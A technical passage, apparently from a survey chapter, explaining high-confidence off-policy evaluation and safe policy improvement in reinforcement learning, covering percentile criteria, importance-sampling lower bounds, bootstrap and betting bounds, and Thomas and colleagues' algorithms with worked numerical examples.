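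Dividing $\delta$ by $|S|$ makes the guarantee more conservative, and so does taking a low percentile in every state at once. Suppose again that a policy's performance is the sum of contributions from 25 states with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1. At $\delta = 0.05$, the true percentile of the sum lies 8.2 below its mean. The percentile update uses $\alpha = 0.002$, subtracts 2.88 standard deviations in each state, and guarantees a level 72 below the mean. Elliptical credible regions for 4 actions and 25 possible next states would subtract 7.3 standard deviations per state and guarantee a level 183 below the mean. The percentile update therefore removes more than half of the elliptical regions' excess distance, but its guarantee is still nearly nine times as far from the mean as the true percentile. Lobo and colleagues say their main limitation is that they ignore correlations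 between states and actions, and they consider a tractable percentile update that accounts for these correlations infeasible.

The gap closes with more data. The proven loss bound has the same form as the span-based bound but replaces the span with the distance between a high and a low percentile of the next value. Under the normal approximation, the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ and grows with the number of states only as $\sqrt{\ln(|S|/\delta)}$. When $\alpha$ is small, the percentile is harder to estimate well. At $\alpha = 0.002$, for example, only 2 draws in 1,000 lie below it, so the analyst needs many thousands of draws.

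Their experiments measure something different from Behzadian and colleagues'. They planned with one set of posterior models, evaluated each policy on a second set, and recorded the 5th percentile of its performance there. The figures therefore measure how good the policies are, not how tight their guarantees were. The two population columns differ in the number of posterior samples.

| Method, $\delta = 0.05$ | RiverSwim | Inventory | Population (small) | Population |
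|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile update | 68.5 | 458.0 | −3,102 | −4,577 |
| Credible region, $L_1$ | 67.3 | 369.7 | −5,615 | −6,013 |
| Credible region, reshaped $L_1$ | 67.9 | 454.1 | −5,290 | −5,408 |
| Soft-robust | 61.8 | 460.6 | −3,647 | −6,933 |
| Confidence region, reshaped | 50.8 | 0.0 | −8,640 | −9,164 |

The percentile update did clearly better than the credible regions in population, a pest-control problem. Its margin in RiverSwim was smaller than the uncertainty of the estimate (±5.1), and in inventory it beat the reshaped region by less than 1%. The soft-robust method did best in inventory, and at $\delta = 0.3$ it was also ahead in RiverSwim and population. Lobo and colleagues say this method maximises average performance over models, and it offers no guarantee. An average can reasonably replace a percentile when the analyst tolerates a fairly high risk, and sometimes when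 the tolerated risk is low.

### Averaging over the worst models

Chen and Bowling took another route in 2012, which was to change the criterion to one that is easier to optimise. Their $k$-of-$N$ measure draws $N$ models from the posterior, evaluates the policy in each, and averages its performance over the $k$ worst. The measure is the expected value of this average over repeated draws. In terms of percentiles, the weight it gives to the percentile $x$ is

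$$\frac{N}{k} \Pr\big(\text{at most } k-1 \text{ of the other } N-1 \text{ draws fall below } x\big),$$

which never increases with $x$. With $k = 1$ and $N = 10$ the weight is $10(1-x)^9$, ten times the even weight at the very bottom and only 2% of it at the median. With 50 of 1,000 draws, the measure is close to CVaR at $\delta = 0.05$.

Chen and Bowling's condition for tractability is that weights must not increase from a lower percentile to a higher one. CVaR meets this condition because it puts equal weight on the lowest $\delta$ share and none above. The worst case also meets it because all its weight is at the bottom. A single percentile fails because all its weight is at that percentile, with none below it.

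The reason for the condition is easiest to see when transitions are known and only rewards are uncertain. Performance in each model is then linear in the frequencies $x(s,a)$. The average over the $k$ worst models is the smallest average over any $k$ of the $N$ models. A minimum of linear functions has no separate peaks, so small improvements from any starting policy lead to the maximum. The $k$-th worst value is the sum of the $k$ worst minus the sum of the $k-1$ worst, and a difference of two such functions can have any number of peaks. In the earlier toy problem with actions A and B and three models, the second-lowest value had peaks at 5.33 and 6. The average of the two lowest values rises to 4 when the policy chooses A a third of the time, stays there until the share of A reaches 5/7, and then falls.

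Meraklı and Küçükyavuz describe Chen and Bowling's measures as easy to approximate for any probability distribution, but uncertain transitions complicate this. Setting $k = N$ gives the posterior mean, which is NP-hard to maximise over a list of models. Suitable weights remove only the difficulty of deciding which models to ignore.

Since CVaR never exceeds the percentile at the same $\delta$, the best CVaR is also a lower bound on $y^*$. In the decision with 11 trials, the new action's CVaR at $\delta = 0.20$ lay between its worst case and its percentile. An analyst who cares about how large a shortfall is may want CVaR anyway, in which case its distance from the best percentile does not matter.

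### Searching over sampled models

Meraklı and Küçükyavuz keep the percentile and accept the cost of an exact search. In the notation used here, with $n$ equally likely models $P_1, \dots, P_n$, their program is

$$\max_{\pi,\,y,\,b} \; y \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(\pi, P_j) \ge y - M(1 - b_j), \quad \sum_j b_j \ge (1-\delta)\,n, \quad b_j \in \{0, 1\}.$$

Here $b_j$ is the binary variable for model $j$, and the constant $M$ is large enough that the constraint always holds when $b_j = 0$. The models can come from any posterior, or from several forecasting tools that give different predictions, and the program fully accounts for correlations between states.

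The program isn't linear, since performance involves products of the policy's probabilities and the values of states. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz obtain an exact linear version only for deterministic policies, but the best policy may be randomized. In their example, two actions cost 0 and 2 in one model and 2 and 0 in the other, and the two models are equally likely. At 90% confidence and $\gamma = 0.9$, always taking the same action has a discounted cost of 20, while tossing a coin at each step has a discounted cost of 10.

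The tests of the method involved stocks of relief goods. Most of the problems reported had 6 to 16 states, 3 to 5 actions and 50 to 500 models. At 95% confidence, the basic program solved 60 of 225 problems within an hour, and preprocessing raised this to 146. Preprocessing mainly works by solving each model separately for its best and worst policies. If even the best policy for a model costs more than a level already achieved, the program can ignore that model from the start. If the worst policy is good enough, the program can count the model as satisfied.

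These problems are far smaller than the catalogue company's, but they show how much an approximation loses. Compared with the policy that is best in the average model, the best policy found lowered the cost at 95% confidence by 3.8% on average and by 23% at most. A planner who learned the true model before choosing a policy would have lowered it by only another 4.8% on average, so no search could have gained more than that. A search restricted to policies that send fewer vehicles when more stock is on hand was much faster than the full search, taking about 11 minutes on average, and in almost every problem it found a policy at least as good as the full search's best.

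Such a program computes the percentile from the sampled models, and the solver selects which of them to ignore. The result is therefore subject to the optimizer's curse, and the policy's percentile will usually be somewhat lower on fresh draws from the posterior.

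## How can logged trajectories give a lower bound on a new policy's performance?

The guarantees so far all depend on a model of the transition probabilities. Estimating this model from counts requires repeated observations of the same states, which the log may not contain. If a web shop describes each visitor with 31 numbers, for example, hardly any two visitors are ever in the same state. But the log does contain complete trajectories and their returns. The behaviour policy produced these returns, and importance sampling reweights them to estimate the new policy's performance. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, used the reweighted returns to compute a lower bound on that performance that holds with a chosen confidence.

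### Reweighting trajectories

The probability of a trajectory $\tau$ under a policy $\pi$ is a product of the probability of the starting state, the policy's action probabilities and the transition probabilities. If the analyst divides this by the trajectory's probability under the behaviour policy $\pi_b$, everything except the action probabilities cancels. What remains is the importance weight:

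$$w(\tau) = \frac{\Pr(\tau \mid \pi)}{\Pr(\tau \mid \pi_b)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The weighted return is $X = w(\tau)\,R(\tau)$, where $R(\tau)$ is the discounted return, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its average over trajectories from the behaviour policy is

$$\sum_\tau \Pr(\tau \mid \pi_b)\, \frac{\Pr(\tau \mid \pi)}{\Pr(\tau \mid \pi_b)}\, R(\tau) = \sum_\tau \Pr(\tau \mid \pi)\, R(\tau) = \rho(\pi).$$

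Each logged trajectory gives an unbiased estimate of the new policy's performance without requiring the analyst to estimate transition probabilities. The recorded states don't have to satisfy the Markov property, as long as both policies base their actions only on what the log records. The calculation does require the behaviour policy's action probabilities. An advertising system can store these, but a clinic whose doctors decide case by case would have to estimate them.

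If the new policy sometimes takes an action that the behaviour policy never took, the log contains no trajectories with that action, so the sum leaves out their returns. Rescaled returns are never negative, so the omission can only lower the average. Thomas and colleagues prove that a lower bound on this smaller average is still a valid lower bound on $\rho(\pi)$, though it may be very loose.

### A few trajectories carry most of the average

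Suppose each trajectory has 10 steps, with two possible actions, A and B, at each step. The behaviour policy takes each action with probability 0.5, while the new policy takes A with probability 0.9. Each logged A multiplies the trajectory's weight by 1.8, and each logged B multiplies it by 0.2.

| Steps with the preferred action | Share of logged trajectories | Weight | Share of the average weight |
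|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 357 | 35% |
| 9 | 1.0% | 39.7 | 39% |
| 8 | 4.4% | 4.4 | 19% |
| 7 | 11.7% | 0.49 | 6% |
| 6 or fewer | 82.8% | at most 0.05 | 1% |

A trajectory that matches at every step has weight $1.8^{10} \approx 357$ and occurs about once in 1,024. About 1% of the log therefore determines almost three quarters of the estimate.

With returns in [0, 1], the weighted returns lie between 0 and 357. For $n = 10{,}000$ trajectories and $\delta = 0.05$, Hoeffding's inequality subtracts

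$$357 \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2 \times 10{,}000}} \approx 4.4$$

from the average. Performance can't be below 0 or above 1, so the resulting bound is useless. The analyst would need about 76 million trajectories to reduce the subtraction to 0.05.

The estimate itself is fairly accurate. If every trajectory has a return of 1, the weighted returns have a standard deviation of 11.8, so the average of 10,000 of them has a standard error of only 0.12. Hoeffding's inequality gives a much looser bound because it uses only the range of the weighted returns.

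### Cutting off the tail

Maurer and Pontil's 2009 inequality uses the sample variance as well as the range, and divides the range by $n$ instead of $\sqrt{n}$. In the example with a constant return of 1, it subtracts 0.32 for the variance and 0.31 for the range, assuming that the sample mean and variance equal their true values. This gives a positive lower bound of 0.37.

Thomas and colleagues improve on this by replacing every weighted return above a threshold $c$ with $c$ itself. Write $Y_i = \min(X_i, c)$ for the cut values, $\bar Y$ for their average and $V$ for their sample variance. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

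$$\rho(\pi) \;\ge\; \bar Y \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{2V \ln(2/\delta)}{n}} \;-\; \frac{7c \ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

Cutting a value never raises it, so the mean of $Y$ is at most the mean of $X$, which is at most $\rho(\pi)$. The cut values lie between 0 and $c$, so Maurer and Pontil's inequality gives a lower bound on the mean of $Y$, and therefore on $\rho(\pi)$. This bound does not depend on the largest possible weight.

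In the example, the best threshold is 39.7, the second-highest weight. Cutting there lowers the average from 1 to 0.69, but the subtractions shrink to 0.11 and 0.03, and the bound rises from 0.37 to 0.54. The best threshold depends on the amount of data. With a million trajectories, the last term is small even for $c = 357$, so it is best not to cut at all, which gives a bound of 0.96.

Choosing the threshold $c$ from the same values used to compute the bound would introduce the optimizer's curse, so Thomas and colleagues choose it using a separate twentieth of the trajectories. For each candidate threshold, they compute the mean and variance of the cut values in this sample and use them to predict the bound that the formula would give for the number of remaining trajectories. They take the threshold with the highest prediction and compute the actual bound from the other 95% of the data.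 In the ten-step example, holding back a twentieth lowers the bound by only about 0.005. In his dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Thomas instead sets aside a fifth, which would lower the bound in the example to 0.52 but makes the choice of $c$ more reliable when the log is small.

Bottou and colleagues independently published a similar method in 2013. They set the threshold at the fifth-largest weight in the same data used to compute the bound, and replaced larger weights with zero. Because the threshold depends on the data, their bound is approximate. In Thomas's grid-world tests, it was also looser than his exact bound, although an approximate bound should be tighter. He suspects the choice of threshold is the cause, but replacing a large weight with zero also discards more than replacing it with $c$.

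The method can combine data from several behaviour policies, each with its own threshold. It is much less suited to upper bounds, because cutting values off at a threshold lowers their average. The analyst can get an upper bound on performance by applying the same inequality to $1-R$ instead of $R$. A lower bound of 0.3 on the average of $1-R$ gives an upper bound of 0.7 on performance.

### Mountain car and advertising

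Thomas and colleagues compared the inequalities on a simplified version of mountain car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They used 100,000 trajectories of at most 20 steps. The weighted returns averaged 0.191, and the largest observed was about 316, but the largest possible was over a billion.

| Inequality | Information used | 95% lower bound |
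|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | average, range | −5,831,000 |
| Maurer and Pontil | average, variance, range | −129,703 |
| Anderson | all observed values in order | 0.055 |
| Thomas and colleagues | average and variance of cut values | 0.154 |

The best threshold was around 100. Anderson's 1969 inequality also does not depend on the range, because it uses the observed distribution and so depends only on the largest value in the sample. However, it requires all the data to come from one behaviour policy, and it is loose for distributions without a long tail. In Thomas's later experiments, it sometimes gave the highest exact bound when there were few trajectories, but both bounds were then too low to be very useful.

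The advertising test used a simulator that Adobe trained on data from the website of a Fortune 50 company. The state was a vector of 31 features, the policy chose between two groups of advertisements at each of 20 steps, and the return was the number of clicks. Visitors clicked so rarely that most trajectories had a return of zero. The behaviour policy averaged about 0.0765 clicks per trajectory and the new policy about 0.086, a gain of 12%.

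With 2 million trajectories, the 95% lower bound on the new policy was 0.077, just above the behaviour policy's performance. Thomas and colleagues thought such a small guaranteed gain might not be worth the cost of switching, so they collected another 3 million trajectories, which raised the bound to 0.0803. They then deployed the new policy in the simulator for a million trajectories and recomputed the bound from all 6 million. The paper prints the result as 0.81, apparently a slip for 0.081. Each bound has a 5% chance of being too high, so the chance that at least one of the three is wrong could be as large as 15%. A company that recomputes the bound until it likes the result needs to allow for this.

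Thomas repeated the exercise with data from another company, using only 100,000 trajectories of 10 steps each. The behaviour policy had a click rate of 0.432% per visit. The lower bound on the new policy's rate was 0.447%, and its true rate in the simulator was 0.496%. The shorter trajectories and a different kind of weight both helped. A reward can't depend on later actions, so the analyst can weight each reward using only the action probabilities up to that step. In the ten-step example, the weight of a reward at the first step would then be at most 1.8 instead of 357.

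Inverting the formula gives the confidence with which performance reaches any level the user chooses. Thomas plots this confidence for all levels and recommends the curve to people deciding on a new policy. The stated confidence holds for each point on the curve separately, but not for all points simultaneously.

### Student's t and the bootstrap

The exact bound is cautious because it makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution beyond non-negative values. Thomas and colleagues, in their paper on policy improvement, also consider two approximate bounds. The simpler one is the one-sided t-test, which again treats the average, here the average $\bar X$ of the weighted returns, as normally distributed:

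$$\bar X - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\, t_{1-\delta,\,n-1},$$

where $\sigma$ is the sample standard deviation and $t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}$ the corresponding percentile of Student's t distribution. In the ten-step example, this gives 0.81, compared with 0.54 for the exact bound.

The assumption is false for any finite log, but the error usually makes the bound too low, which is the safe direction. In the ten-step example with 500 trajectories, 61% of logs contain no full match, and the average weight in those logs is around 0.65 instead of 1. High estimates tend to come with large sample variance, so the t-test subtracts more from them. For example, a log with two full matches gives an estimate of about 2.1 but a bound of only about 0.4.

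The bootstrap replaces the normal distribution with one estimated from the sample. The analyst draws $n$ values from the log with replacement, records their average, and repeats this 2,000 times. A plain 95% bound would be the 5th percentile of the recorded averages. The version that Thomas and colleagues use, called the bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap or BCa, picks a different percentile to allow for asymmetry. It takes the percentile $\Phi(z_L)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and

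$$z_L = z_0 - \frac{z - z_0}{1 + a(z - z_0)}.$$

Here $z$ is 1.645 for $\delta = 0.05$. $z_0$ is positive if more than half of the resampled averages lie below the sample average, and $a$ is a measure of skewness, computed by leaving out one observation at a time. In the ten-step example, both are about 0.045, so the method would use roughly the 7th percentile instead of the 5th and give a slightly higher bound.

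To compare error rates, Thomas and colleagues drew samples from a gamma distribution with mean 100, shape 2 and scale 50, which has a long upper tail. They varied the sample size from 20 to 2,000 and ran 100,000 trials. The exact 95% bound was never above the true mean. The t-test's error rate was well below 5% for the smallest samples and approached 5% as samples grew, while the bootstrap's stayed around 5%. When Thomas repeated the test with a million trials and samples as small as 5, the bootstrap's error rate was somewhat above 5%.

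The gamma distribution is a mild test, however, because its skewness is 1.4, while the weights in the ten-step example have a skewness of 27. The average of 10,000 such weights is about as skewed as the average of 27 gamma draws, so even a large log can fall at the small-sample end of the test, where the normal approximation is poor. An analyst therefore can't judge whether an approximate bound is reliable from the number of trajectories alone.

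### Self-normalised weights

Much of the noise in the example comes from the weights. Even when every trajectory has a return of 1, the estimate varies because the weights happen to average more or less than 1. Self-normalised importance sampling, also called weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of $n$:

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i R_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

If every return is 1, this estimate is always 1, but in general it is biased in small samples. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels and the estimate is that trajectory's return, which on average equals the behaviour policy's performance. As the number of trajectories grows, the estimate approaches the new policy's performance.

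Thomas obtained his tightest bounds by combining the bootstrap with a self-normalised estimate. But when the new policy was worse than the behaviour policy and there were few trajectories, the error rate was far above 5%. He argues that this does little harm if the user only wants to know whether the new policy beats the behaviour policy, since the bounds seldom exceeded the performance of the better policy. The argument fails when the user requires less than the behaviour policy already achieves. For example, a clinic may need a cure rate of 0.5 when its present policy achieves 0.7 and the new one 0.4. With a bound of 0.6, the clinic would wrongly approve the new policy, even though the bound is below the present policy's cure rate.

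*Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij et al., 2021) gives a lower bound that accounts for both the spread and the bias of the self-normalised estimate. The bound covers only contextual bandits, which are one-step problems with a context, an action and a reward.

### Bootstrapping with a model

In longer problems, a model can reduce the noise by combining pieces of different trajectories. Hanna and colleagues (2017) resampled the log many times and evaluated the new policy on each resample, using either a model estimated from that resample or an estimate that combines a model and importance weights. They took a low percentile of the results as the bound. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, note that this method had no proof that its error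 rate approaches the intended level as data accumulate.

Wang and colleagues' own method estimates an MDP from the log and uses it to generate new logs. The behaviour policy chooses the actions in each new log, and the analyst estimates the new policy's performance from it in the same way as from the original log. The spread of these estimates around the original one gives the confidence interval. Wang and colleagues prove that the interval's coverage approaches the intended level if the behaviour policy visits every state-action pair that the new policy uses.

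The proof covers only large samples, and the experiments show how much this limitation can matter. In cliff-walking, an agent loses 1 point per step and 50 for falling off a cliff. The table shows how many of 100 simulated logs from a different policy gave a 95% interval that contained the new policy's true performance.

| Trajectories | Model-based bootstrap | Resampling whole trajectories |
|---|---|---|
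| 50 | 72 | 93 |
| 100 | 86 | 99 |
| 200 | 88 | 94 |
| 500 | 95 | 93 |
| 1,000 | 94 | 94 |

With 50 trajectories, the model-based intervals averaged 687 points wide and still missed the true value too often. Those from whole trajectories were 944 points wide, and neither kind was precise enough to help anyone decide. In the other test problem, with 100 trajectories, the model-based intervals had nearly the right coverage and were narrower, at 1.36 compared with 1.53. These are two-sided intervals, so the figures don't show how often the lower end alone was too high.

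### Betting and smoothing

Researchers studying contextual bandits have recently looked for inequalities that handle long tails better than truncation does. One approach derives the bound from a betting game. To test a candidate mean $m$, a gambler starts with 1 dollar and multiplies it by $1 + \lambda(X_i - m)$ after each observation $X_i$. The stake $\lambda$ is fixed in advance and small enough that the money can't become negative. If the true mean is $m$, the expected amount stays at 1 dollar, so the gambler ends with 20 dollars or more at most 5% of the time. The analyst rules out every $m$ for which the gambler ends with at least 20 dollars, and the lowest remaining value is a 95% lower bound.

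The game works without an upper limit on $X$, so large values don't have to be cut. In the ten-step example with 10,000 trajectories and a stake of $\lambda = 0.003$, the bound is about 0.77 if each weight occurs as often as expected. This is close to the t-test's 0.81 but doesn't rely on the t-test's false assumption. The stake of 0.003 suits these weights, and an analyst with real data would first have to find a suitable stake.

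*Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) uses betting to get both lower and upper bounds on a policy's value, and proves a limit on the width of the interval between them. For the upper bound, it applies the betting game to $w(1-r)$, where $r$ is the reward, much as Thomas applies the cut to reversed returns. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes another alternative, from 2024, that smooths the weights logarithmically. This method's bounds remain valid when the analyst also uses them to choose a policy, whereas the fixed-cut bound covers one policy chosen beforehand.

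### Good averages with bad single runs

All these bounds are on the average return, so they address only parametric uncertainty. Suppose a treatment policy is guaranteed an average score of at least 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee would hold if every patient scored 0.6, or if 60% scored 1 and the rest scored 0. Because no score exceeds 1, the bound limits the share of patients who score 0.1 or less, but only to $0.4/0.9$, or about 44%.

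*High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (Chandak et al., 2021) extends the approach to the variance of returns. The variance equals the average squared return minus the square of the average return, and importance sampling can estimate both terms from the log. Subtracting a lower bound on the second term from an upper bound on the first gives an upper bound on the variance, with half of the allowed failure probability assigned to each bound. For example, if the average squared return is at most 0.45 and the average return is at least 0.6, the variance is at most $0.45 - 0.36 = 0.09$.

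This rules out the policy that gives 40% of patients a score of 0, because its variance is 0.24. But by the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, a variance of 0.09 allows up to 26% of patients to score 0.1 or less. A clinic that worries about very bad outcomes would do better to bound their frequency directly.

The analyst can bound the share of acceptable runs from below by replacing each return with 1 if it reaches an acceptable level and 0 if it doesn't, then computing a lower bound on the weighted average. In the ten-step example with 10,000 trajectories, the analyst could certify only 54% of runs as acceptable with the cut inequality, even if all of them were. Counting failures instead can give a better bound. If the log contains no failures, the weighted failure counts have an average and a sample variance of zero, so only the range term in Maurer and Pontil's inequality remains. The failure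 rate is then at most 31%, and the analyst can certify 69% of runs as acceptable from the same log without any cut.

Bourigault and Bourigault (2026), in *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification*, study this difference in contextual bandits. Their example is an operator who wants evidence that at least 99% of requests to a language model will cost no more than a budget. Let $p$ be the required share, $W$ the largest weight, $K$ the number of candidate policies and $\gamma$ the margin by which a safe policy meets the requirement. For a family of problems with rarely taken actions, they prove that the necessary number of observations is of the order of

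$$\frac{W(1-p)\ln(K/\delta)}{\gamma^2}$$

if the analyst has the full log. If the company has kept only the weighted records of requests within budget, $1-p$ becomes $p$, which at $p = 0.99$ is 99 times as large. The reduced records show that a request went over budget but not which action caused it. For a fixed list of candidate policies, storing the sum of the weights and the sum of their squares as well is enough to recover the bound based on failures, with no new data.

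*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) bounds the error in the whole estimated distribution of outcomes at once, so users don't have to choose one acceptable level beforehand. The guarantee that Bourigault and Bourigault study, like the percentile criterion, limits how often costs exceed the budget but not by how much.

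## How did Thomas and colleagues turn such bounds into safe policy improvement?

A lower bound from reweighted returns is valid for a policy that the analyst picked before looking at the data. But the analyst usually has to search for a better policy in the same log. Thomas and colleagues designed an algorithm that can use one log both to search for a policy and to bound its performance, and still meets their safety requirement that the probability of returning a policy with performance below $\rho_-$ be at most $\delta$.

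### One candidate and one test

A simpler method would compute lower bounds from the whole log, choose the policy with the highest bound, and accept it if that bound reaches $\rho_-$. Thomas reports in his dissertation that this method made far too many errors in preliminary experiments.

The cause is the multiple comparisons problem, as in the example with ten policies, where picking the best-looking one raised the failure rate to about 40%. If the analyst tests even two policies just below $\rho_-$ at 95% confidence on the same data, the probability that at least one passes by mistake can rise from 5% for a single policy to 9.75% if the mistakes are independent and 10% if they never coincide.

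The analyst could divide $\delta$ among the candidates. With ten candidates, each would then have to pass at 99.5% confidence. For a normally distributed estimate, this widens the safety margin from 1.645 to 2.58 standard errors. (Planning for the worst plausible model needs no such correction, because its bounds hold for every policy at once.)

Thomas and colleagues avoid the problem by testing only one policy. Their algorithm puts a fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set. It uses the training set to search for a single candidate policy, then uses the test set to compute a lower bound on the candidate's performance. If the bound is at least $\rho_-$, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found". Testing on only four fifths of the data widens the margin by about 12%, no matter how many policies the search considered.

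The algorithm fixes the candidate before it uses the test set, so the bound is valid for that candidate. If the candidate's performance is below $\rho_-$, it can pass only if the bound exceeds its true performance, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. This is true whichever candidate the training set produces, so it is also true on average over training sets. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on how the algorithm searches for a candidate.

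### Choosing a candidate that will pass

The search does determine how often the algorithm finds an improvement. The policy with the highest estimated performance may be a bad candidate if its estimate is too uncertain to pass the test. Thomas and colleagues therefore score each policy $\pi$ by

$$f(\pi) = \begin{cases} g(\pi) & \text{if } b(\pi) \ge \rho_-, \\ b(\pi) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

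Here $g(\pi)$ is a self-normalised estimate of performance, and $b(\pi)$ is a prediction of the lower bound that the test will produce. Suppose $\rho_-$ is 0.50 and the search has found three policies:

| Policy | Estimated performance $g$ | Predicted bound $b$ | Score $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The algorithm picks B. A has the highest estimate but would probably fail the test, and C would pass more easily but is worse than B. If no policy looks likely to pass, the algorithm picks the one with the highest predicted bound.

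The algorithm predicts the bound from the average and standard deviation of the weighted returns in the training set and the number of trajectories in the test set. If a log of 1,000 trajectories is split into 200 for training and 800 for testing, and the standard deviation is 1, the predicted t-test margin is about 0.06. Using the size of the training set instead would give a margin of 0.12.

These predictions are also subject to the optimizer's curse, since the algorithm looks for the policy with the best score on a small sample. Thomas says candidates often looked safe in training and then failed the test. The guarantee still holds when this happens, but the user gets no new policy.

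### Mixing with the initial policy

When there are few trajectories, Thomas and colleagues limit how far the candidate can move from the initial policy $\pi_0$. They search only among mixtures

$$\mu(a \mid s) = \alpha\, \pi(a \mid s) + (1-\alpha)\, \pi_0(a \mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the initial policy takes an action with probability 0.4, the mixture takes it with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7, whatever $\pi$ is.

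Mixing also keeps the importance weights small. In the earlier ten-step problem, a new policy that always takes the same action can give a trajectory a weight of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, but with $\alpha = 0.5$ the largest possible weight is $1.5^{10} \approx 58$. But a small $\alpha$ also rules out the best policies.

The algorithm chooses $\alpha$ by cross-validation. It divides the training set into up to 20 parts, finds the best mixture for a given $\alpha$ using all parts but one, and scores that mixture on the remaining part. It repeats this for each part and each candidate $\alpha$, then keeps the $\alpha$ with the highest average score. This uses only the training set, so the test remains valid. Cross-validation can be too cautious. In a gridworld experiment with 700 trajectories, Thomas found that cross-validation slightly reduced performance when the algorithm used the bootstrap, because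 overfitting was no longer a problem.

A mixture holds the new policy back equally in every state, including states where the evidence is strong. Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, hold it back only where good policies differ. They consider one-step problems with two treatments. Their method uses half of the data to find the policy with the highest estimated value and all others whose estimates are close to it. Each of these alternatives defines a policy that abstains wherever the alternative and the top policy choose different treatments, and the method uses the other half of the data to choose among these abstaining policies. When a policy abstains, it can leave the decision to an expert or a safe default. Suppose the data strongly support a new drug for patients of a common type but include only 20 patients of a rare type. A mixture with $\alpha =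 0.5$ would move halfway towards the new drug for everyone, while an abstaining policy could switch all the patients of the common type and leave the others on their present treatment. Sawarni and colleagues apply the method to safe policy improvement and compare it with the 2015 algorithm in simulations.

### Safe and semi-safe algorithms

Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm safe if its guarantee holds for any setting of its tuning parameters and assumes only that the environment is a fixed MDP, possibly one in which the policy sees only part of the state. Their algorithm is safe when it uses the exact bound, which cuts off large weighted returns. It is only semi-safe when it uses Student's t-test or the bootstrap, because its guarantee then also relies on a false but reasonable assumption, such as that the average is normally distributed.

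Thomas and colleagues defend semi-safe algorithms by pointing out that a fixed environment is also an assumption. If customers' behaviour drifts from month to month, treating a slightly non-normal average as normal may cause less error than treating the environment as fixed. The argument is sensible for advertising, where environments change quickly. It is weaker when the environment is stable and the log is small, because the normal approximation may then be the main source of error.

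### What δ covers

Because $\delta$ is a share of all data sets, it doesn't limit the share of returned policies that are bad, meaning below $\rho_-$. If an algorithm returns a policy from 6% of data sets and a bad policy from 5%, the guarantee holds at $\delta = 0.05$, although 83% of the returned policies are bad. In general, this share is at most $\delta$ divided by the probability of returning anything:

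| Data sets from which the algorithm returns a policy | Largest possible share of returned policies that are bad, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 6% | 83% |
| 5% or fewer | 100% |

Thomas gives the extreme example of an algorithm that returns "no solution found" with probability $1-\delta$, whatever the data. This algorithm is safe by definition, but if the user sets $\rho_-$ above the performance of the best possible policy, every policy it returns falls short of $\rho_-$. We can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the algorithm either returns a policy that reaches $\rho_-$ or returns none, but not that a returned policy reaches $\rho_-$.

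In the dissertation, Thomas changed the method's name from "high confidence policy improvement" to "safe policy improvement" because the old name wrongly suggested that the algorithm would improve the policy with high probability.

The held-out test comes close to the 83% case only if nearly all data sets lead to a candidate just below $\rho_-$. Candidates further below pass much less often. If the estimate is normally distributed, a candidate one standard error below $\rho_-$ passes only 0.4% of the time. So when $\rho_-$ is slightly too high, most returned policies may be bad, but they will usually fall short of it by less than one standard error. But with little data, one standard error can be a large difference in performance.

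A user with a single log can't observe how often the algorithm would return a policy from other logs. A high $\rho_-$, a small log or a poor search each make the algorithm less likely to return a policy, so they are reasons to be more cautious about a policy that passes.

### Repeating the procedure

A company that keeps collecting data can run the algorithm again and again. Thomas and colleagues call this version Daedalus, after the mythological father who told Icarus to be careful. It keeps a list of policies that have passed, which at first contains only the initial policy. In each round, it

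1. runs the listed policy with the highest predicted performance for a fixed number of trajectories;
2. adds a fifth of them to the training set and the rest to the test set;
3. searches for a candidate and tests it;
4. adds the candidate to the list if it passes and its predicted performance is higher than that of every listed policy, then empties the test set.

In the experiments, $\rho_-$ stays at the initial policy's estimated performance. The guarantee therefore protects against falling below that level, but a later policy may still be worse than the one it replaces. Users who want a stricter guarantee can raise $\rho_-$ over time.

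The 5% limit applies to each round, so the risk adds up over rounds. The 2015 paper stated that the probability of ever adding a bad policy in $k$ rounds is at most $\min(1, 2\delta)$. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to

$$\min(1, k\delta).$$

For ten rounds at $\delta = 0.05$, the original formula gives a limit of 0.10 and the correct one gives 0.50. After 20 rounds, the correct limit reaches 1, so it guarantees nothing. If the rounds were independent, the limit for ten would be $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$, but they share a training set, and Thomas says it remains to be shown whether this smaller limit holds.

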